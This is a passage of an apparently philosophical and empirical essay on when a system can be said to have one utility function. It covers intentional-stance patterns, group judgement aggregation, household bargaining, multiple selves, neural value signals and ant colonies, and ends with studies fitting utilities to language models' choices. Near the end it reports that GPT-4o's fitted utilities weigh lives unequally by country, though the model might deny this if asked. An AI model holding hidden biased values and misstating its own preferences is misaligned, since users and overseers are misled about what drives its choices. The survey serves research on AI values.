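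A thermostat is a borderline case of agency. We could say it believes the room is cold and wants to warm it, but the same device could control the water level in a tank. If we gave it more ways to learn about the room, and had it buy its own fuel and check for draughts, its mechanism would suit fewer other jobs. Describing it as an agent that wants a warm room would then explain more of what it does.

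### One system, several patterns

Dennett argued that even someone who could predict all behavior from physics would miss something without the intentional stance. He was responding to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will respond in the same way. Martians who saw only particles would predict every case correctly without noticing what the cases had in common.

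Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this more exact. A pattern exists in data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, with five black bars on a white background. Listing the dots takes 900 bits, or 900 answers to yes-or-no questions, while describing the bars takes far fewer. If a printer gets some dots wrong at random, the description must also record the errors. With 1% of the dots wrong, an efficient code needs about 73 bits to record them. With 25% wrong it needs about 730, so the bars are still a real pattern, though a noisy one. With 50% wrong it needs all 900, and no pattern is left.

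Two people can find different patterns in the same data and both be right. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot by assuming that the bars will continue, and allows for frequent errors. Brown has found some order in those errors, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but each prediction takes him much longer. Both make money, and Jones may make more because he can place more bets.

One system can also contain patterns at several levels. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is either on or off. At each step, a cell stays the same if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, becomes or stays on if exactly three are, and becomes or stays off otherwise. This rule alone determines what happens. Yet some patterns of cells travel across the grid, and in principle one could use such patterns to build a computer that plays chess. Predicting its next move from the rule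 would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised that it was playing chess could instead look for a good move and predict that. This prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes vastly less work.

A firm and its staff can both pass this test, whereas in a random crowd only the individual members pass. Suppose one shop in a bakery chain is losing money. If we treat the chain as an agent that wants profit, we can predict that it will close the shop, without knowing who will sign the order. If we treat the shop's manager as an agent who wants to keep her job, we can predict that she will blame the roadworks outside and ask for another six months. Each description lets us predict something that the other doesn't.

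### What we must choose before we find an agent

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about whether something is an agent depends on four earlier choices, which together they call a *reference frame*. Their field is reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to achieve goals through experience. They use a standard definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Each of these properties depends on one of the four choices.

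Someone must decide where to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The same is true of a learning program that uses a neural network. We could count the whole network as the agent, or count only its last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment. This choice can change which policy is best, because the two possible agents receive different inputs.

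Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which causes we include in our model. A bird clearly flaps its own wings and a wrecking ball clearly knocks down a wall, but other cases are less obvious. If a model of the bakery chain includes only head office's orders and the shops' opening hours, the shops only follow orders. If we add what each manager knows about her customers, some of the changes in opening hours begin in the shops.

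We need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful to attribute to a system. Without one, we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° wants the room to be at 20°, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that gives zero to everything also fits any behaviour, since no behaviour can score higher than another. To rule out such goals, researchers may prefer simple reward functions or ask, as Dennett does, whether a goal helps to explain what the system does.

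Finally, we have to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so its output adapts to the temperature. But it always responds to a given temperature the same way, so we could also say that it follows a fixed rule and never adapts.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their examples show that more than one choice is often reasonable, not that all choices are equally good. They themselves suggest that we might choose the frame that predicts or explains the most. They also say that their argument is purely philosophical so far, with no exact definition of a frame and no proof that agency depends on one.

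### Whether agency is only in the observer's eye

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency is frame-dependent, it is a property of someone's perspective and not an objective feature of the system. They prefer to look at how a system processes information, because behaviour can be misleading. The best poker player can lose because of bad cards, and two systems can act alike for different reasons.

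They divide systems into three classes. If I(t) is a system's input at time t, R(t) its output and ε(t) random noise, a Class I system follows

R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t),

where α(t) may vary over time but doesn't depend on the input. A simple reflex works like this. In a Class II system,

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t),

where T is a fixed rule that can transform the input more thoroughly and draw on memory. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being one isn't enough.

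Looking inside the system is a good idea, but sorting systems into the three classes still requires a frame. A program that learns by adjusting a set of stored numbers, w, seems to belong in Class III, because its response to a given input changes as w changes. But the procedure that adjusts w never changes, so if we count w as part of the program's memory, the whole program follows one fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Thermostats raise a similar problem, because the paper puts "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

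A better reply to the objection is that a relative property can still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h, her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. She has no speed independent of a reference frame, but anyone who says she is moving at 50 km/h relative to the ground is wrong. Similarly, Dennett holds that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is a "perfectly objective" fact.

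In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) shows how such a mistake can happen with agency by measuring how much difference a simulated system's choices make to the world outside it. When an outside timetable drives the system, the system seems to have one bit of control if we mistake the timetable for its own choice, but none if we model the timetable correctly. The measure depends on which variables we track and over how long, but treating the timetable as the system's choice is still an error.

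The comparison with velocity is limited because physicists have an exact rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and nobody has one for agency. Without such a rule, two people who use different frames may not be able to tell whether they really disagree.

### When a group disagrees with all its members

The strongest examples of agents at more than one level are groups whose judgements differ from those of their members. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

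| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers aren't. If the court votes directly on liability, it finds the defendant not liable. If it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results, it finds him liable. This is an example of the *discursive dilemma*, in which a group can't both adopt the majority's view on every question and be sure of being consistent.

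List and Pettit proved that other voting rules don't solve the problem. They considered procedures that work for any consistent views the members might have, treat all members alike, and treat all questions alike, so that the answer to each question depends only on the votes on that question. No such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

For three judges, the table alone almost proves the result. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" have exactly two supporters each, so the court must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must find the defendant liable even though it has denied that there was a contract.

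A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It could let one member decide everything, or vote only on the premises. Majority voting also works if the members can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each claim are all on one side of its opponents. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every question.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with a lasting purpose will come under pressure to put consistency first. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes, and in June to spend more on defence. If a majority then votes in September to spend more on everything else, the party will look ridiculous, even if each member's views are consistent. To avoid this, the party has to let some earlier decisions settle later ones.

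Such a group can reach a judgement that none of its members shares. In Pettit's example, three workers own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
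|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company, voting on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pettit concludes that the company is an agent distinct from its members, because it forms consistent judgements and acts on them. He sees nothing mysterious in this, since if we copied the workers' views and their willingness to follow the procedure, we would also copy the company's judgements. He grants that the company has no senses of its own and forms views about only a few things, and he calls such agents "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". List (2021) likewise counts corporations, courts and states among the groups that can act as agents.

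If the workers' votes reflect what they want, the company also breaks the Pareto condition, because it gives up a pay rise that all of them would rather keep. Even if one utility function fits the company's choices, it can't be a sum of the workers' utilities with positive weights. The workers agree only because each rejects a different premise, much as the two duellists agreed to fight for opposite reasons. That gives the company some reason to discount their agreement, but doing so would be odd for a company that exists for their benefit.

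*Group Agency*, a later book by List and Pettit, claims that facts about group agents don't readily reduce to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this doesn't follow from the fact that a group may believe something few of its members believe. The group's belief could still depend in a simple way on a weaker attitude its members hold. For instance, each worker might accept the purchase as company policy while thinking it a mistake.

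This is a good objection to the claim about reduction, but the case for treating the company as an agent doesn't need that claim. A supplier who asked the three workers whether they favoured the purchase would hear three noes and wrongly expect to lose the sale. The workers would also have said no if they had all rejected every premise, and then the company would have kept the money, so their answers don't determine what the company will do. The supplier would predict the sale better by finding out what the company has already decided about the premises and assuming that it will be consistent.

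### Two coins and no common goal

The company has a procedure for reaching joint decisions, but many sets of agents don't. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied to Jan Kulveit's dialogue with a toy model of two players who may each toss a coin. The model applies to any set of agents. We can ascribe a goal to the set only if some beliefs and some utility function would make its choice the single best one.

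If both players toss their coins, each passes this test. The first player may want the coins to match and expect her opponent to counter any fixed choice.

| Her choice | What she expects her opponent to play | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Toss the coin | Heads or tails | 1/2 |

Tossing her coin is the first player's only best choice. We can explain the second player's toss in the same way, by supposing that he wants the coins to differ and expects her to match any fixed choice he makes.

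The pair fails the test. Once we draw the boundary around both players, no opponent is left outside it, so tossing both coins can't be better than choosing the pair's favourite result.

The answer changes again if we add a third player, who tries to guess how both coins will land. Suppose the pair wants the guess to be wrong and thinks that the guesser will foresee any fixed choice. The chance of a wrong guess is 0 if neither player tosses, 1/2 if one does and 3/4 if both do. Tossing both coins is now the pair's only best choice, so we can ascribe a goal to the pair. But we can't ascribe one to all three players together, because they again have no opponent.

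Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic. It also fits individuals too easily, because we can explain a great many choices by supposing that the person expected a disaster if they chose anything else. A result that rules out a common goal is therefore more informative than one that allows it.

### One question with several answers

Dennett imagines his Game of Life computer playing chess against itself. The cells have no preferences worth mentioning, because their rule is enough to predict what they will do. Each player has its own utility function, which gives 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. If we add these with equal weights, the total is 1 whatever the result, so the machine as a whole is indifferent to who wins. Whether "it" has one utility function therefore depends on whether we mean the cells, a player or the whole machine. Similarly, a utility function could account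 for every choice that the bakery chain makes without revealing anything about what its managers want.

Once we have settled what the system is and what counts as an outcome, a claim about its utility function can still be false. The three directors whose majority votes form a circle each have a utility function over the three plans, but the board has none, and describing the directors instead doesn't give it one. We can also test a description by betting on its predictions. Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers find.

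Two descriptions at the same level can sometimes work equally well. Suppose Brown and Jones ascribe different utility functions to their friend Ella. Both functions predict most of her choices, and each fails where the other succeeds, with no pattern in the failures that either man could use to improve his own. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which function is hers. This differs from having incomplete preferences, since Ella may never be stuck between two options. Dennett expects such ties to be very rare for people, because we do so many different things that two very different interpretations would hardly ever work equally well. They should be more common for simple devices such as the thermostat.

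## Evidence from people, households and animals

No observation could settle which of the two utility functions was really Ella's. For households, economists have found a test that can distinguish one utility function from several, because a single maximiser's purchases must be consistent with each other in a way that a couple's purchases need not be.

### What couples buy

Suppose a woman who lives alone buys food, books and records. The price of records rises by a cent, and she receives just enough extra money to stay as well off as before. She buys a few more books. If the price of books rises by a cent instead, and she is again compensated, she buys a few more records. If she maximises one utility function, she must buy as many extra books in the first case as extra records in the second.

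This follows because the cost of keeping her at a given level of utility can't depend on the order in which prices change. If records go up first, she then pays the extra cent on every book, including the additional ones she bought because records were dearer. If books go up first, she pays it on the additional records instead. Both routes lead to the same prices and the same utility, so they must cost the same, and the two additions must match. In symbols, write

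Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ · ∂xᵢ/∂m,

where xᵢ is the quantity she buys of good i, pⱼ is the price of good j and m is her income. The last term is the effect of the compensation. The *symmetry condition* is that Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ for every pair of goods.

A hypothetical couple has $400 to spend, and each partner controls half. Each spends half of their share on food. She spends the rest of hers on books, and he spends the rest of his on records. Each item costs $1. If the price of records rises by 1%, the couple needs $1 in compensation. They split it, so she has 50 cents more and buys an extra quarter of a book. If the price of books rises by 1% instead, he buys an extra quarter of a record. The two changes are equal, so the couple passes the test.

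But suppose he sells records for a living, and a 1% rise in their price gives him enough extra say at home to move $2 from her share to his. She now has $198.50 and buys 99.25 books, 0.75 fewer than before. A rise in the price of books still adds a quarter of a record, and no single utility function fits both responses.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what a couple's purchases should look like if the partners bargain efficiently, however they do it. By the frontier argument, such a couple maximises a weighted sum of two utility functions, but prices and income may change the weights. The condition on their purchases is therefore weaker:

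Sᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ, with Σᵢⱼ = Σⱼᵢ.

Here bⱼ is how far a compensated rise in the price of good j shifts the weight between the partners, and aᵢ is how much purchases of good i respond to such a shift. Moving $2 from her to him always means one book fewer, one record more and the same amount of food, whatever caused the move. A price that shifts half as much money must therefore have half the effect on each good. If no price shifts the weights, every bⱼ is zero and the couple looks like one person. (With fewer than five goods, any pattern of asymmetries could have this form, so the test needs detailed spending data.)

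Browning and Chiappori tested both conditions on surveys of household spending in Canada. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for single people, and they did not reject the weaker condition for couples. If poor data or a bad statistical model had caused the rejection for couples, they would probably have rejected symmetry for single people too.

This is good evidence that two utility functions fit a couple's purchases better than one. However, the weaker condition is harder to violate, so its success is weaker evidence than the stronger condition's failure. The method also assumes that similar households have similar tastes, since it compares households that faced different prices. A single function could still fit if a couple's tastes were allowed to depend on prices, but that would be redescribing outcomes until something fits. The result concerns only fit, so it doesn't show whether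 couples argue, take turns or follow habits.

Not all households bargain efficiently. In Burkina Faso, Christopher Udry found that farming families put less labour and fertiliser into plots controlled by women than into similar plots controlled by men. Extra fertiliser does less good on a field that already has plenty, so these families could have grown more by moving some of it to the women's plots. Their choices fit neither a single utility function nor an efficient coalition. Perhaps a wife can't make a binding promise to share the extra crop, which is the same enforcement problem David and John had with their pizzas.

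### Planners, doers and successive selves

In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed that one person can resemble a firm whose owner and managers want different things. A *planner* cares about the person's whole life, while at each moment a *doer* decides what the person does and cares only about that moment. The planner can make the doer feel guilty about spending, which makes spending less enjoyable, or can remove some of the doer's options in advance.

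Someone with one stable utility function and a constant discount factor would never pay to lose an option, because she could ignore it. Thaler and Shefrin's model predicts that people will pay, and some do. Christmas clubs, savings accounts once popular in the United States, paid little or no interest and discouraged withdrawals before December. If an employer starts paying $100 a month into a worker's pension, a person with one stable function should save roughly $100 less elsewhere, since she was already saving what she wanted to. In Thaler and Shefrin's model, total saving should rise, because the doer can't get at the pension. Surveys did find that workers with pensions saved no less than others, but people who like saving may also look for jobs with pensions.

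The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a person as a series of selves with no permanent planner. Each self discounts the future *hyperbolically*, so that a reward of size A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD), where a higher k means more impatience. Suppose k is 1, and every week a person can have a reward of 50 or wait one more day for 90.

| When the person chooses | Value of the 50 | Value of the 90 |
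|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | 6.25 | 10 |
| At the last moment | 50 | 45 |
| At the last moment, for this week and the next two together | 59.6 | 60.6 |

A week ahead she intends to wait, but at the last moment she gives in. If she treats today's choice as a precedent for the next two weeks, she again prefers to wait. With a constant discount factor, treating the choice as a precedent wouldn't change her preference, because the ratio of the two rewards' discounted values would be the same every week, and so would the ratio of their totals.

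Each self wants later selves to wait but wants an exception for itself. If it makes one, later selves have less reason to expect that waiting today will be followed by waiting next week. Ainslie's account therefore predicts that a single lapse can do much more harm than the cake itself, and that dieters will prefer sharp rules to vague ones and look for excuses, such as a birthday, that won't set a precedent. Thaler and Shefrin's model explains less clearly why one lapse should matter so much, since the planner is still there the next morning, and a stable utility function doesn't explain it at all.

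Ainslie also found something like commitment in pigeons. In an experiment published in 1974, ten pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once or refrain and get more food later. Most pecked nearly every time. Three of the ten regularly pecked a key of another colour beforehand when doing so would remove the temptation, and they didn't peck it when it had no such effect. A far-sighted planner seems a lot to attribute to a pigeon, and the hyperbolic discount curve is enough to explain what these three did.

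Paying to lose an option doesn't prove that there is more than one self, however. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed how one utility function can account for it, if what the person ranks is menus instead of meals. Let u be how good a dish is for her on reflection and v how tempting it is. A menu is worth

the highest u + v on the menu, minus the highest v on the menu.

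Suppose salad has u = 6 and v = 0, and cake has u = 2 and v = 5. A menu with only salad is worth 6. If the menu also has cake, she orders the cake, because its u + v is 7 and the salad's is 6, and the menu is worth 7 − 5 = 2. She would pay to eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake, and she eats cake wherever it is served, yet her ranking of menus never changes. Redescribing the outcome to include the menu is fairly unobjectionable, because anyone can see what is on the menu.

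One utility function over menus and a planner-doer model fit the same evidence about commitment. The effects of a single lapse would be a better test of Ainslie's theory of multiple selves. None of this evidence bears on how a person ought to choose, since someone who learns that she has a planner and a doer still has to decide whether she should always follow the planner's preferences.

### One value signal or two

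Some researchers have looked for the two sides in the brain. They started from a formula that the economist David Laibson applied to saving. In it, a reward with utility u is worth u today but βδᵗu after a delay of t. The factor δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, which is below 1, reduces the value of every delayed reward. If β is 0.8 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, $10 today is worth more than $11 tomorrow (10 versus 8.8), but $11 in a year and a day is worth more than $10 in a year (8.8 versus 8).

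In 2004 the psychologist Samuel McClure, with Laibson and two others, scanned the brains of 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, payable between the same day and six weeks later. Several areas, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were about equally active whatever the delay. When people turned down money they could have had that day, these lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were more active than the first group. McClure and his colleagues concluded that β and δ reflect separate brain systems, which seem much like a doer and a planner.

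Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007), in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, object that a single system would give the same result. People value immediate money more, so an area that tracks how much they value an offer will be more active when one of the offers is immediate. To find an impatient self, one would need an area that discounts more steeply than the person does. If someone is indifferent between $20 now and $40 in a month, an area that discounts more steeply than they do should respond more to the $20, and one that discounts less steeply should respond more to the $40. An area that tracks the person's overall valuation should respond equally to both.

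They ran this test on ten people, who chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum six hours to six months later. The most impatient person's discount rate was more than ten times that of the most patient. In each person, activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex followed that person's own discount curve. No area they examined followed a steeper or shallower curve.

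Their test is the better one, and it favours a single signal as the mechanism. This doesn't show that there is a single self, because several parts of a mind could also produce one signal after resolving a conflict between them. Glimcher and colleagues limit their claim to the processes that lead directly to the choice. The result also doesn't establish one *stable* utility function, because the discount curves were hyperbolic.

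A second experiment posed a problem for both sides. Glimcher and colleagues gave a new group of people the original choices mixed with others in which even the earliest payment was 60 days away. Each person's curve was as steep for these later choices as for the original ones, if one measures delays from the earliest payment on offer. Laibson's formula implies that people should be much more patient about the later choices, since no payment is immediate. People seemed to want their money as soon as possible, whether that meant today or in 60 days.

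If people followed this rule in every choice, their preferences could run in a circle. Suppose someone wants twice as much money for waiting an extra 60 days and three times as much for waiting an extra 120, whenever the wait begins. She prefers $20 today to $39 in 60 days, because she would want $40, and she prefers $39 in 60 days to $77 in 120 days, because she would want $78. But she also prefers $77 in 120 days to $20 today, because $60 would have been enough. Someone could profit by trading with her, as the dean could with the scholar. No utility function over dated payments fits these choices. Laibson's formula doesn't fit them either, because at any given moment it also assigns each payment one number.

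### Whether the brain has a common currency

In 2012, Glimcher and the neuroscientist Dino Levy made the broader argument that the brain converts rewards of every kind into one *common currency* and chooses the option with the highest value. If they are right, the woman with separate functions for portfolios and careers would already value both on a common scale, and a global utility function could exist in the brain as well as being an as-if representation.

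A good deal of evidence suggests that the brain values different kinds of things on a common scale. The review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* lists studies in which the same regions, chiefly the striatum and the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, track how much people value money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. When people traded money for a look at attractive faces, activity in part of this area tracked the rate at which they made the trade. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes similar behaviour in single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. These neurons respond to an odour that goes with a particular juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

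Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes such values. They object mainly that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with it, including attention, arousal and the vigour of a movement. The neural signals also don't behave as a utility function should. In one early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The neurons may just be adjusting to the range of rewards on offer, but Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the neurons reflect a comparison the brain has already made.

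They also describe how an agent could choose well without values. Some learning programs adjust their tendency to take each action without estimating what each action is worth. Offered four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a program can end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets three drops, and a utility function fits its choices perfectly, but you can't tell from those tendencies that two drops are better than one, or that the last two actions are equally good.

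A 2015 experiment suggests that people sometimes learn this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often in one setting, and which of two other options lost less often in another. The experimenters then offered them a choice between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. People tended to choose the losing option, apparently because it had been the right answer in its own setting, even though the other option could only have won them something. The sensible rankings they had learned within each setting did not combine into a sensible ranking of all four options. This result bears on how people should choose as well as on how they do, because the participants did worse by a standard they presumably accepted. Hayden and Niv acknowledge, though, that a brain that rescales values to fit each setting could produce many effects of this kind.

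They propose a stricter test of the common currency. If a neuron encodes value on a real scale, it should respond the same way to a single offer of 0.10 ml of juice and to two offers of 0.05 ml presented in a combination the animal has never seen. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried this.

Other researchers have moved from recording neurons to interfering with them. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) found that weak electrical stimulation of a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the comparison between two juices without changing how much the monkey valued either. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes such experiments, together with the recordings, as "a long-sought validation for the construct of value". Knudsen and Wallis point out in *Taking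 stock of value in the orbitofrontal cortex* that people with damage to this region have particular trouble making decisions while their other abilities remain intact.

Results from rats are less consistent. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, switching off the orbitofrontal cortex while a rat was choosing had no effect, but switching it off later in the trial impaired the rat's learning from the result. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* instead found that rats needed the region to weigh up offers. However, the rats in the first experiment were choosing from experience instead of comparing offers in front of them. Perhaps the brain computes values for only some decisions, a possibility Hayden and Niv allow.

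The stimulation experiments show that value signals are more than correlates of choice, but they tested only choices between juices, a domain as narrow as portfolios. The evidence that crosses domains, such as money against faces, is still mostly correlational, so the case for a *global* currency in the brain is weaker than the case that the brain computes values at all. Whether the brain computes values also doesn't determine whether one utility function fits a person's choices, since rules of thumb could produce consistent choices and computed values could change from one day to the next.

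### Ants alone and in colonies

An option's utility doesn't depend on what else is available, so adding an unattractive third option should never reverse someone's preference between the first two. In people and other animals it often does, especially when the third option is a *decoy*, which is clearly worse than one of the first two but not so clearly worse than the other.

The biologist Stephen Pratt tested decoys on colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, which have to agree on a new nest when they move. The ants like a dark interior and a small entrance. Nest A was darker and nest B had the smaller entrance, and Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that 26 colonies split about equally between them. A decoy that resembled B but was even brighter inside should have made B look better by comparison, but neither it nor the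 other decoys made a difference.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, then gave a choice of this kind to single ants as well as to whole colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two good nests depending on which decoy they had met, but the colonies didn't. A single utility function over nests therefore fits the colonies' choices in this experiment but not the isolated ants'. The reverse was true of the three company directors, who were each consistent while their board was not. Harsanyi's theorem can't explain the ant result, because it builds a group's utility function from its members' utility functions.

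Sasaki and Pratt's explanation is that no ant in a colony has to make the whole decision, and an ant that never compares the nests can't be misled by the comparison. Hayden and Niv describe a similar process in honeybees. A possible hive site varies in about twenty ways that matter, and each scout checks only three or four of them, and does so poorly. She advertises the site if it seems good enough, and the sites compete for supporters until one wins. The swarm usually chooses well although no bee has worked out what any site is worth. A utility function can therefore fit the swarm's choices well without any mechanism that calculates utilities, which is one reason Hayden and Niv think the brain might also choose without calculating them.

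A lone ant choosing a nest is doing a job that ants normally share, so its mistakes may be weak evidence of how it behaves as a member of a colony. Also, when two nests are about equally good, an ant swayed by a decoy loses little, so it is hard to call its choice a serious failure.

New options can also change a colony's preferences. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, modelled groups in which each animal that settles on an option attracts others to it. If this feedback is too weak, the group fails to agree, and if it is too strong, the group sticks with whichever option got an early lead. The best strength depends on the number of options. A colony with feedback suited to two nests may therefore change its preference when it finds four, even if the nests themselves haven't changed. So a colony's resistance to one kind of decoy doesn't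 show that it has a utility function that would hold in every situation.

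## Evidence from language models

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer each question with no memory of the others, whereas people who answer the same question a thousand times remember their earlier answers. Researchers can therefore ask a model to compare hundreds of outcomes and check whether one utility function fits all its answers.

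### From answers to a utility function

In the usual experiment, researchers describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and tell the model to reply with only one letter. A might be "You receive a pet parrot" and B "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The reply can change between attempts, so researchers record how often the model picks each outcome and look for scores for the outcomes that would explain these frequencies.

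The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one way to do this in 1927. In his account, an outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ². Each time the agent chooses, it draws a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the agent picks x about 76% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models on people's choices, gives each outcome a single score θ:

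P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(x) − θ(y))).

A gap of 1 between the scores means the model chooses x 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Researchers fit the scores to the model's choices on some pairs and then try to predict its choices on others.

Such a fit always exists for any single question. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this follows from how a language model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes a score for every possible token, and a token's probability depends on its score exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. So every language model is a noisy utility maximiser over its next token, much as every policy maximises one of Shah's made-up functions. But the model computes new scores for each question, so the claim that it has a utility function is trivial unless an outcome must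 keep the same score whatever the model compares it with.

Forced choices also hide gaps in preferences. If Sartre's young man had to choose A or B and picked each half the time, he would look indifferent unless researchers also tested whether slightly improving one option changed his choices.

### Coherence and scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied Thurstone's formula to 23 language models' choices among 500 outcomes. The more capable a model was, the more accurately a single set of scores predicted its choices. More capable models were also more decisive and less often had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent that tossed a coin for every choice would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models did so in less than 1%.

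The scores also behaved more like the utilities of an expected utility maximiser in more capable models. In these models, the score of a lottery was closer to the average score of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average for the possible Democratic winners. The fitting method doesn't force this result, because it treats a lottery as just another outcome.

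The researchers also asked open questions instead of forced choices, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's score from activity inside the network, and in larger models these estimates approached the accuracy of the scores fitted to choices. This suggests that the models represent something like utility internally, but, as with the recordings from animals' neurons, it doesn't show that the representation causes the choices.

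The best-known results are exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted the utility of saving N lives with the curve a·ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by 2.3 times a, then one life in the country with the higher b is worth ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. In the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. If asked directly, the model might answer that it has no such preference.

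GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later also followed a hyperbolic discount curve, as people's and pigeons' often do, and the curve fit larger models better. If a model discounts this way from the moment of each choice, its preferences will shift as a reward gets closer. One utility function can therefore fit its choices among 500 outcomes even if no single function fits its choices at every time.

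The method makes models look more orderly than they are in one respect. The researchers showed the model each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, and the fit would record indifference even though the model had ignored the outcomes.

Quick one-letter answers may make models look less orderly than they are. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied these axioms more often than models that didn't.

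### One noisy ranking or several

A fitted utility function treats the remaining inconsistencies as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption with seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. For each task, every model compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items, in four wordings and both orders, with random labels for the options.

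Their test uses a property called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, and the same kind of noise affects all three scores. The gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the gaps inside it, so the agent should choose A over C at least as reliably as it chooses A over B or B over C. In symbols, if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then

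P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C)).

An agent with several rankings can break this rule. Suppose that before each answer it picks one of these at random:

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.3 |

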